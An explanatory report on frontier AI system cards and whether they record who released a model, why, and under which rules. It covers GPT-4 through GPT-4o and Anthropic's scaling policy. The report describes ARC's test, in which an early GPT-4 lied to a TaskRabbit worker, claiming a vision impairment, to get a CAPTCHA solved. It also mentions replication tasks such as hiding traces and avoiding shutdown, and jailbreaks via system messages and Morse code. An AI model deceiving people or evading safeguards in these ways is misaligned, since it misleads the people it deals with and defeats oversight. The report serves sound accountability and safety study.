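# Frontier AI system cards as records of release decisions, 2023 to 2026

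## What a system card is and what a record of a decision contains

A system card is a document in which an AI developer reports the tests it ran on a model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Developers usually publish the card on the day they release the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, use the term "system card". Google calls its equivalent a model card, but this report uses "system card" for both. The first such documents were a page or two long, but by 2026 many cards for frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable models, were more than 200 pages long.

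Before a system card appears, somebody at the company has made a release decision about whether to give people outside the company access to the model, to whom, when and under which safeguards. The card may not explain that decision, though readers may naturally assume it does because it comes out with the model. A developer can describe a model in great detail without mentioning who chose to release it, or why.

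### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of the much smaller model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a short record of how well it performed for different groups of people. The proposal was a response to products such as face recognition software that failed on darker-skinned women, a flaw discovered only after the products were in use. The paper's template has nine sections, running from basic details and intended uses through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. The paper includes completed cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

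None of the nine sections concerns the decision to release. The template has an entry for "decision thresholds", but these are numerical cut-offs, such as the score above which the software labels a face as smiling. Mitchell and her co-authors wanted to help other people make decisions, such as customers comparing models or policymakers considering how a system might fail. They assumed the developer had already decided to release. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for standardized reporting of test results, points out that the template also has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments.

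The newer name came from Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), which announced a prototype covering the software that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. Meta reasoned that a product usually combines many models, so a card for one of them leaves most of the product unexplained. The same image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one system and help choose which posts to recommend in another. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Procope, Cheema and colleagues set out the design: a diagram of the components, links to the model card for each, and a walkthrough of one example input. They criticized existing documentation as "necessarily descriptive in nature" because its question-and-answer lists failed to show how several models interact. Their design was meant to better explain how a system works, and it did not include the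 reasons for launching one.

Six days after Meta's announcement, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) used the term "system card" in *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* for a scorecard of audit results. OpenAI took its usage from Meta.

OpenAI published an early system card with DALL·E 2, an image generator it previewed in April 2022. The document was titled "Risks and Limitations", but OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) refers to it as a system card. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers to red-team the system (deliberately try to make it fail or do harm). OpenAI followed one of their main suggestions, to limit the first release to trusted users, and gave about 400 people access for non-commercial purposes only. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told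 Vox that some researchers were keen to release the system because they saw others catching up. In May, OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 more people a week, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).

Those details cover much of a release decision: who got access, on whose advice, under what competitive pressure, and when the limit was loosened. But they were in different places, and the remark about competitors appeared in a journalist's interview.

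The GPT-4 card followed in March 2023, and that September OpenAI published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. A footnote in it traces the form to Mitchell's paper, Meta's announcement and the DALL·E 2 document. Meta had used "system" to mean a product built from many models, but OpenAI used it to mean one model together with its safeguards. For example, OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse to identify people in photographs, and ran images through separate text-recognition software so that a moderation filter could catch forbidden requests written inside them.

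Including safeguards brought the system card closer to recording the release decision, because a company chooses its safeguards. But a list of safeguards doesn't show whether the company would have held the model back without them.

### Two older kinds of decision record

Public agencies have had to write down their decisions for much longer. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as building a dam or approving a mine, before going ahead. For the largest effects, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, which is often very long. Rules from 1978, reprinted in the Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA and Agency Decisionmaking* (2002), also required the agency to publish a much shorter document, a "concise public record of decision", when it decided.

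The agency had to state its decision in the record, identify all the alternatives it had considered, and specify which was best for the environment, even if it had picked another. It had to explain how it had balanced the environment against economic, technical and policy considerations. It also had to state whether it had adopted all practicable means of reducing the environmental harm and, if not, why not. If it promised such measures, it had to adopt and summarize a programme for monitoring and enforcing them. A companion rule required public comments and the agency's responses to accompany the proposal through internal review, so that the deciding officials could consider the objections.

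These government-wide rules no longer exist. President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order behind them in January 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, removed the rules through an interim rule that February and made the removal final on January 8, 2026, in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The act is still in force and agencies must still prepare impact statements, but the requirements for a record of decision now depend on the agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must still prepare one when it writes an impact statement, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records of decision*, which was in force in June 2026. The National Capital Planning Commission, which reviews federal building plans in Washington, has kept nearly all of the 1978 list in its section of the Code. The Army Corps of Engineers,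 which issues permits for work in rivers and wetlands, requires less. Its *Decision documents* says the Corps "may" publish a short notice that an official has certified that the Corps considered all the relevant information. Such a notice gives the public very little information about the decision beyond the fact that the process has ended.

A decision record can include replies to objections, and the final rule of January 2026 is a good example. The council received about 108,000 submissions, about 90,000 of them form letters. It grouped the substantive comments, summarized each group and replied. For instance, when commenters asked for at least 90 more days to respond, the council replied that the law had not required it to invite comments at all. No comment changed the outcome, but a reader can see what the opponents argued and judge whether the replies address it.

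Drug approvals leave a fuller record. When the FDA approves a drug whose active ingredient is new, it must publish the file behind the approval within 30 days, under a 2007 amendment to federal drug law. The file contains the assessments by the agency's own physicians, statisticians and other specialists, along with a summary review. That review must note important disagreements, whether with the manufacturer or within the review team, and how the agency resolved them. Senior officials add a decision document, which must include their own analysis if they disagree with the summary review. The file also names the staff who took part in the decision and agreed to be named.

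The FDA's file on eteplirsen, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, documents a disagreement between senior officials over whether to approve it. The manufacturer had evidence that the drug slightly raised levels of a protein that patients lack. The law allows early approval based on such indirect evidence if the effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Ellis Unger, who headed the office handling the application, concluded that the rise was too small to meet this standard. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, concluded that it was sufficient and decided to approve the drug. Unger appealed to the agency's commissioner, Robert Califf, who let Woodcock's decision stand. The FDA approved the drug in September 2016 and published memoranda by all three. It also required a further trial to confirm the benefit, and could move to withdraw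 the approval if the trial failed.

### The seven questions

Neither record is complete. The 1978 rule covered alternatives well but did not require the name of the person who decided, while the drug file covers names and dissent best. Together they give us seven questions that a record of a decision should answer and that we can ask of any system card.

1. What did the developer decide? "We released the model" could describe a preview for 400 people or a launch to everyone, so the answer has to include who gets access, when, and with which safeguards.
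2. Who decided? This could be a chief executive, a committee or a board. "We" is a poor answer, because it hides whether the people who ran the tests also made the choice.
3. Under which rule? Unger and Woodcock disagreed about the evidence but argued over the same legal standard. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is usually its safety framework, a policy it publishes to say which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards.
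4. On what evidence? This is narrower than asking which tests the developer ran. It asks which results bore on the choice.
5. Against which alternatives? A developer can usually delay, release to fewer people, add safeguards or keep the model in-house.
6. Over which objections? They might come from employees or from outside testers. Silence here is hard to read, since it may mean that nobody objected or that nobody wrote the objection down.
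7. What would reopen the decision? For eteplirsen it was a failed trial. For a model it might be a new way around the safeguards, or a test result above some stated level.

There are fair objections to holding cards to this standard. The FDA judges someone else's product under a statute, whereas an AI developer judges its own, largely under a policy that it wrote and can rewrite. Nobody designed the system card as a decision record. Some evidence is also dangerous to publish. Meta warned in its 2022 announcement that too much detail could help attackers reverse-engineer a system, and the problem is worse for tests of whether a model can help make a weapon. But most of the seven answers, such as the name of the person who decided, are short and would not help an attacker.

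Demands for documentation can also make documents too long. In 2025 the US Supreme Court complained that agencies afraid of lawsuits were preparing ever longer impact statements. This problem affects the impact statement, not the record of decision, which the 1978 rules kept separate and concise. Most of a 200-page system card corresponds to the impact statement. The seven questions are meant to establish whether the card also contains the few pages that would correspond to the record.

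A fully documented decision can still be wrong. Unger thought the FDA was making a mistake with eteplirsen, and the file includes his reasons along with the approval. The file is valuable because outsiders can use it to find the exact point of disagreement.

### Sorting the sentences of a card

To apply the questions, a reader has to distinguish four kinds of statement that most cards contain. Here are four invented sentences about an invented model, K.

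- "K accepts text and images and can write and run computer code."
- "Volunteers planning a laboratory procedure scored 31 out of 100 on average with K's help, and 27 with only a search engine."
- "Because this gap is smaller than the ten points at which our safety framework demands stricter safeguards, we judged our standard safeguards sufficient."
- "On March 3 our chief executive approved K for release to all paying customers with the standard safeguards, and declined a proposal to wait for a second trial."

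The first statement is a description of K and supports no conclusion about whether to release it. The second is evidence, a test result that could bear on the decision, but on its own it doesn't show whether a gap of four points is alarming or trivial. The third gives the grounds by connecting the result to a rule and stating a conclusion. The fourth is the decision, and it also identifies who made it and one alternative.

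If the company had kept K in-house, the first three sentences could still appear in the card word for word. The third could remain because a company may find its safeguards sufficient and still hold a model back for other reasons, such as cost. Only the fourth would be false. A finding that a model falls below a danger threshold, which is among the most common conclusions in the later cards, is therefore grounds for a release, not the decision itself. Even with all four sentences, a reader of K's card would not learn who proposed the second trial or why, or what result would make the company reconsider.

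Evidence and grounds are harder to tell apart in real cards. In the GPT-4V card, OpenAI reported evidence that the model read medical images inconsistently, with medically trained testers finding it sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same question. OpenAI wrote that it therefore did not consider the model fit for any medical function. That conclusion is grounds for a warning to users. It does not explain why OpenAI thought the model ready for release with that weakness, though a reader sorting quickly could easily count it as if it did.

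A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with each piece of evidence attached to the part of the argument it supports. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them. A system card does not require such an argument, so a developer can report test results in one without ever claiming that the model is safe enough.

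## March 2023: the GPT-4 card

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. In the seven months between, the company tested the model, trained it to refuse harmful requests and prepared to monitor its use. The *GPT-4 System Card*, about 60 pages long, is the company's account of that period. OpenAI also printed it as an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the paper that announced the model.

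The copy of the card that OpenAI now hosts differs slightly from the original. One passage describes how users could get GPT-4 to pass forbidden requests to the image generator DALL·E 3 by writing them in Morse code, but OpenAI did not release DALL·E 3 until the autumn of 2023. OpenAI does not mark the passage as a later addition. This hardly matters in a description of a model, but a reader using the card as a record of the release decision needs to know what the company knew on the day it decided.

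### What OpenAI tested

The card compares two versions of the model. OpenAI trained "GPT-4-early" to follow instructions but gave it few safeguards. "GPT-4-launch", the version it released, had further training to be helpful and harmless. When OpenAI discussed GPT-4's risks, it usually described the early version, to show what the model could do with minimal safeguards. So most of the vivid examples of danger come from a version that the public never received. OpenAI also wrote that it had cherry-picked the examples.

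The card omits custom fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on its own data, and image input. GPT-4 could already interpret pictures, as OpenAI showed in the technical report with a joke photograph of a phone charger, but OpenAI did not publish an assessment of the risks of image input until six months later.

Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields including nuclear risk, chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education to probe the model. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its recruitment method favoured risks that academics and AI firms already worried about. The experts tested early versions and versions whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI's own staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, four days before release.

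Testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. It also produced useful information about companies more likely to violate US export restrictions. However, the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers often contained mistakes that would have delayed someone making a weapon. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was by itself "an insufficient condition for proliferation", which is true but does not rule out that access would help. OpenAI did not say how many saved hours would have been too many. It added that the testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model this way.

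One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools, including ones that searched the scientific literature, planned how to synthesize compounds and checked whether a supplier sold them. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, GPT-4 used the tools to find similar compounds that were for sale. When the tester tried to buy one, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address but delivered the compound to the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had made an error or knew that the tester worked at a university, and wrote that this needed further investigation.

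The main evidence on the launch version is a set of comparisons with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse partly by using GPT-4 itself as a grader. The grader read each answer alongside a written rubric and sorted it into a category such as "refusal in the desired style" or "contains disallowed content", and the training rewarded the model accordingly. The same method rewarded it for answering harmless questions that the early version had refused, such as where to buy cheap cigarettes. On OpenAI's figures, the launch version

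- responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5,
- followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those about medicine or self-harm,
- produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5, and
- scored 19 percentage points higher at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding claims that a supplied text did not support.

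OpenAI's product page, *GPT-4* (2023), features the 82% figure next to the statement that the company spent six months making the model safer. The figure is a reduction relative to GPT-3.5, not an actual rate. If GPT-3.5 had answered 40 out of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would answer about seven, and if GPT-3.5 had answered ten, GPT-4 would answer about two. The card shows the actual rates in a bar chart but doesn't give a rate that the model had to reach before launch.

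These numbers support a reasonable argument for release, since people were already using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was safer. OpenAI did not make that argument in the card, and it would have covered only part of the risk, because a more capable model can fail less often and still do more harm when it fails, as the weapons tests suggest. OpenAI also published successful attacks on the launch version. One used a system message, an instruction that sets the model's role before the conversation starts, to make the model speak for a misogynist online subculture. OpenAI called system message attacks one of the most effective ways of breaking the model at the time.

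### The test of autonomous replication

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, early access to GPT-4 so that ARC could test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. OpenAI described this risk as speculative but possible with sufficiently advanced systems.

ARC placed the model inside a simple program that allowed it to run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers then asked what would happen if this program ran on a rented server with a little money and an account giving it access to a language model. Could it earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust? They broke the problem into tasks, among them

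- sending a fraudulent message designed to trick a particular person,
- getting a freely downloadable language model to run on a fresh server,
- drawing up a sound overall plan that took account of its own weak points,
- hiding its traces on the server it was using, and
- hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

In the well-known TaskRabbit example, the model needed a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

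ARC nevertheless found the model ineffective at the overall task of replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI disclosed the limits of this finding. ARC had tested several early versions, could not fine-tune any of them, and never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, and limits in both areas had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" about the launch model. In the card's introduction, though, OpenAI summarized the result as showing that "the current model" was probably not yet capable of replicating itself, even though ARC had tested only earlier versions.

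If the early version had managed to copy itself, the stronger launch version almost certainly could have too, and OpenAI would have had a strong reason to delay the release. The early version's failure leaves open whether the launch version could copy itself. The lack of fine-tuning in the test matters somewhat less if customers could not fine-tune GPT-4 at launch, as the card's scope suggests. However, OpenAI warned in the same card that better prompting could also produce jumps in ability.

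The card has no scores for the individual tasks, so readers can't tell how badly the early versions failed. A confident release would have been reasonable if they got stuck on the first step of every task, since a longer memory would hardly have helped, but not if they came close to succeeding. The result might have justified a small release while ARC finished its work, but OpenAI did not connect it to any choice about the launch.

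### The passages closest to a decision

In the section on preparing for deployment, OpenAI called the launch "a balance" between minimizing risk, enabling positive uses and learning from deployment. This is the closest the card comes to giving a reason for the release. The 1978 rules on environmental decisions would have required an agency to explain such a balance. OpenAI did not say how much risk it thought remained, which benefits outweighed that risk, or what it expected to learn from a full launch that it could not have learned from a smaller one.

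OpenAI also wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. That is a long time to hold back a finished model in a competitive industry, and it is evidence of effort. But OpenAI did not describe what had to be true of GPT-4 by the end of that period, so readers cannot tell from the card whether the model was ready after four months or still unready after six.

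One reason for the six months was concern that developers racing to keep up with each other would cut corners on safety. To study this, OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect what it called "acceleration risk". This covered falling safety standards, the spread of bad norms and faster AI development in general. The forecasters predicted that, among other changes, delaying the launch by a further six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce the risk.

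OpenAI replied to the suggestion about publicity, writing that it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity could have limited effect, especially when a model had new abilities that were easy for people to try. It did not reply to the suggestion about delay. The next paragraphs of the card discuss GPT-4's effect on international stability and then the experimental nature of the forecasts. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14.

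OpenAI may have had several reasons not to delay the release. The card does not give the size of the effect the forecasters expected, so it may have been small. OpenAI may have thought that a rival would launch first, or that losing six months of benefits would outweigh any gain from the delay. It may also have trusted the forecasts too little to act on them. Any of these would have been a respectable reason, and OpenAI could have given it in one sentence. It was willing to give such reasons in the technical report, where it cited both competition and safety for withholding the model's size, hardware and training methods.

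Near the end of the card, OpenAI advised developers to apply a precautionary principle, under which a developer should need assurance of sufficient safety for any model above "a safety critical threshold". OpenAI said it was doing the same, but it did not say where the threshold lay or whether GPT-4 was above it.

### The card's answers to the seven questions

1. **What did OpenAI decide?** To launch GPT-4 with refusal training, usage policies and monitoring. OpenAI mentioned "ramping up" access but did not set out who would get the model, or when.
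2. **Who decided?** The card has only "we". The credits in the technical report name Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger as joint leads of the card and Lama Ahmad as the leader of the expert testing programme. Those are credits for the work, and they don't show who approved the launch.
3. **Under which rule?** None that OpenAI named. No developer had yet published a safety framework.
4. **On what evidence?** There is a great deal of evidence, but OpenAI did not identify any result that would have stopped the launch.
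5. **Against which alternatives?** A further six months' delay and a quieter launch. This is the card's best answer, though it lacks the reason for rejecting the delay.
6. **Over which objections?** The card records none, apart from a hint in the acknowledgements.
7. **What would reopen the decision?** OpenAI promised to keep learning and to update its models. It named no event that would lead it to withdraw GPT-4 or restrict access.

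Two months before the launch, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, had published guidance on the third question in a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The framework advised determining whether a system's deployment "should proceed". The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* compared the card with this framework and found that OpenAI's work fitted much of it. But even a developer that follows the framework fully chooses for itself how much risk to accept.

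The acknowledgements contain a hint of objections. OpenAI thanked 41 testers by name there and added that taking part was "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI". Several of them had doubts. ARC wrote that its own testing so far was "insufficient for many reasons", as the Federation of American Scientists reported. Aviv Ovadya, another tester, concluded from the experience that "red teaming alone is not enough". Ovadya wanted companies also to work out how a model might damage an institution and then use the same model to build defences for it.

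Nathan Labenz, also on the list, gave a harsher public account in December 2023. Labenz said the first version he tested would readily help plan a terrorist attack, and that a later version, which OpenAI presented as safer, behaved almost identically. He took these concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. By OpenAI's figures, the launch version was much better at refusing, so the company may well have fixed the problems Labenz saw. The card would have been a natural place to explain this, as the FDA's file on eteplirsen sets out Unger's objections and the replies to them.

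### Who approved releases

The card does not mention the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed GPT-4. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner since 2019, described the board in a statement of its safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit in late 2023. The board, whose processes dated from 2021, was set up to review models before their first release or their use in a product. The two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. Their staff prepared "detailed artefacts" for the board, recording how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. The board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. After the board's review, Microsoft ran its own review for each product.

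In 2023 there was a board, a trigger for its reviews and a set of internal papers, which together would fill several of the gaps in the card. Microsoft did not publish the papers, give the levels or name the board's members. OpenAI did not mention the board in the GPT-4 card, where it only thanked Microsoft's safety teams for their partnership.

Later reports suggest that the board did not control every release. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the journalists found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the joint board. Soon after the Bing chatbot's wider launch, Al-Sibai's *Microsoft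 Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* had described signs of a trial there in late 2022. This earlier article supports the claim that a test took place, but it does not show whether the board had approved it.

Microsoft's account and the New Yorker's may both be right, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before the March launch without having approved the earlier test. Microsoft also described its public launch of the Bing chatbot as cautious, with many rounds of adversarial testing, a limited preview and a cap on the length of conversations. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building the still unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. On either company's account, the public had already used the model before the March launch, which OpenAI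 called "today's deployment" in the card, so the card covers one of several release decisions.

OpenAI's directors seem to have had trouble finding out what the joint safety board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, chief executive Sam Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell them about the test in India, which TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counted among the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss him briefly in November 2023. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

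Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave recorded testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She testified that Sam Altman had said OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether that was true, she said no. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, according to the New Yorker, as cited in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and testified that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, 2026, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*).

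The model may have been reviewed in the end. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a less reliable source than the court reporters, reports that Murati sent it to the board anyway. The testimony also calls for some caution because Musk owned a competitor, and his lawyers used testimony from Murati and others to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported that the jury rejected the suit, which was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. The verdict did not settle who was right about the review.

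If the accounts are roughly accurate, senior people at OpenAI disagreed about which releases needed approval and which had received it. A published line such as "the Deployment Safety Board approved this version on this date" would have let Toner quickly check what she instead discovered later. It would not have shown how rigorous the board's review was. Toner told the court that the board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

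### September 2023: "fitness for deployment"

The GPT-4V card, which covers image inputs, came out on September 25, 2023. In its introduction, OpenAI described tests "built to study the model's fitness for deployment". This wording implies a stronger commitment than the first card did, because a model can turn out to be unfit for deployment.

The card documents more clearly who got access and when. In March 2023 OpenAI began working with Be My Eyes, a company whose app uses phone cameras to describe blind people's surroundings to them. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the new tool until early August, and by September the group had grown to 16,000 people requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. More than a thousand other early users tried the model over three months. OpenAI examined samples of their traffic to see how often people asked it to identify someone, give medical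 advice or solve CAPTCHAs, and adjusted its safeguards in response.

This card also has a target, which the GPT-4 card lacked. OpenAI turned a set of forbidden text requests into screenshots to check that users could not get around the safeguards by putting the words in a picture. The model and its added filters together refused all of them, which met OpenAI's "internal target of a 100% refusal rate". OpenAI did not say that it would have delayed the launch over a score of 99%. Other results have no stated target. The model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs, but the card doesn't show whether OpenAI considered those rates good enough or merely the best it could manage.

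OpenAI came close to properly recording one smaller choice, in two paragraphs of the card. Blind testers asked to have people's faces described to them, since sighted people get that information by looking. OpenAI weighed their arguments against the risks of privacy violations and biased descriptions. It said it would work on safeguards that would let the app describe faces without naming anyone, and that it hoped to allow naming some day.

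OpenAI never stated in the card that GPT-4V as a whole was fit for deployment. Its only explicit verdict on fitness was the negative one about medical uses. OpenAI ran no major new tests for weapons and self-replication because it judged that images did not meaningfully change the model's abilities there, and it wrote that GPT-4V "inherits the assessment" from the GPT-4 card. For self-replication, that assessment was ARC's test of the early versions, which OpenAI had said six months earlier was too limited for a reliable judgement. OpenAI did not say in the new card whether ARC had since tested the final model.

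## September 2023 to February 2025: written risk thresholds enter the cards

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on September 19, 2023, six days before OpenAI published the GPT-4V card. OpenAI followed with a safety framework that December, and Google DeepMind with one in May 2024. Developers could now use their cards to answer the third question, which rule they had applied in making the decision. A developer could report that a model had scored below a threshold written in advance, and a reader could check whether the conclusion followed.

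### How a written threshold works

The frameworks differ in detail but share a sequence of steps.

1. The developer writes down a threshold, meaning a level of some dangerous ability, before it knows how its next model will score.
2. Its staff test the model for that ability. They try to get the best performance they can, often from a version without training to refuse, because a refusal can hide an ability.
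3. Somebody judges whether the results put the model over the threshold.
4. If they do, the developer adds the safeguards that the framework demands, or halts training or release until it has them.

The GPT-4 card gave no risk threshold, so readers could not judge whether saving several hours on weapons research was too much help for the model to give.

The third step still takes judgement. Anthropic (2023) designed the tests in its RSP to trigger slightly below the level it was worried about. If a model triggered one and the stricter safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and study whether the model was dangerous or the test too cautious. If the test was too cautious, the company would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. So a reader who learns only that a model is "below the threshold" can't tell whether it scored low on the test or the company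 decided the test was too cautious. To check the inference, the reader needs the threshold, the result and the reasoning that connects them.

### The first three frameworks

In the RSP, Anthropic set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level was a set of safeguards, and more dangerous models needed higher levels. ASL-1 required nothing and covered systems such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at this level. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it reached a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to copying itself without human help.

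Anthropic promised to test for ASL-3 warning signs every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It would pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Publishing a model card for each significant new model became an ASL-2 requirement. Anthropic also promised to stop offering a released model to new customers if the model later proved able to pass the ASL-3 tests. The policy, rather than a card, therefore answers the seventh question, what would reopen a decision.

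OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group from across the company assesses the evidence and recommends what to do, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI added that its leaders could also decide without the group. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the company for making deployment depend on test results "in a prespecified way".

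OpenAI's framework, for example, scores four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical, once for the model without safeguards and once with them. For CBRN weapons, a low score means the model is about as useful as a textbook or search engine. A model scores medium if it meaningfully helps existing experts create a known threat, and high if it gives that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, or enables an expert to develop a new threat. The highest of the four risk scores is the overall score. The written rule for deployment is, "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." OpenAI described the levels as speculative, but anyone who knows a model's score can apply the rule.

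Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. A model reaches the first autonomy level, for example, if it can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted seven levels and reported that DeepMind planned to run tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute.

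### Claude 3, March 2024

The Claude 3 family was Anthropic's first major release under the RSP. In the abstract of the *Claude 3 Model Card*, Anthropic promised an analysis that included "the catastrophic risk assessments we committed to in our Responsible Scaling Policy". The phrase does not record a release decision, but readers could compare the tests in the card with an earlier commitment. OpenAI could not have written an equivalent phrase in the GPT-4 card because it had made no such commitment beforehand.

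Anthropic classified the Claude 3 models as ASL-2 and judged their catastrophic risk negligible, according to BestHub's *Anthropic Announces Claude 3 Model Family*, a second-hand summary of the launch announcement. The classification supports releasing the models with standard safeguards, but it isn't a decision to release them.

That June, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed the best Claude 3 model to become the company's most capable. In the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, Anthropic said it was adding to the old card because the new model was "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family". Under a framework based on capability, a model's family matters less than what it can do. The addendum does include updated safety test results.

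### GPT-4o, August 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, in May 2024 and published its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on August 8. The card comes closest to recording a decision in its passage on persuasion, where OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had advised a rating of "borderline medium" for the model without safeguards. The group recommended low scores for the other three risks, so the overall score was medium and the rule allowed release. The card identifies a body, a rule and a result, none of which appeared in the GPT-4 card. However, the group's recommendation was about a score, and the framework leaves the release decision to OpenAI's leadership.

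A reader can only partly check OpenAI's persuasion score against the test results. Under the framework, a model scores medium if its content is about as persuasive as ("comparable" to) typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was more persuasive in three of 12 cases but not overall, and OpenAI scored its text just above the medium threshold. It scored the voice version low after a survey of more than 3,800 people, in which GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as a human's and its conversations 65% as much. It is arguable whether 78% is "comparable". OpenAI wrote that it had registered thresholds for these tests in advance, but it did not state them alongside the results.

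The biology score raises a similar problem, because OpenAI did not explain how big an improvement in test answers would have counted as medium risk. Experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat, using the internet, GPT-4o or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. OpenAI scored the risk as low. In *GPT-4o System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) concluded from the same results that GPT-4o "clearly boosts" users. Both could be right, since better answers to written questions may not make anyone more able to build a weapon.

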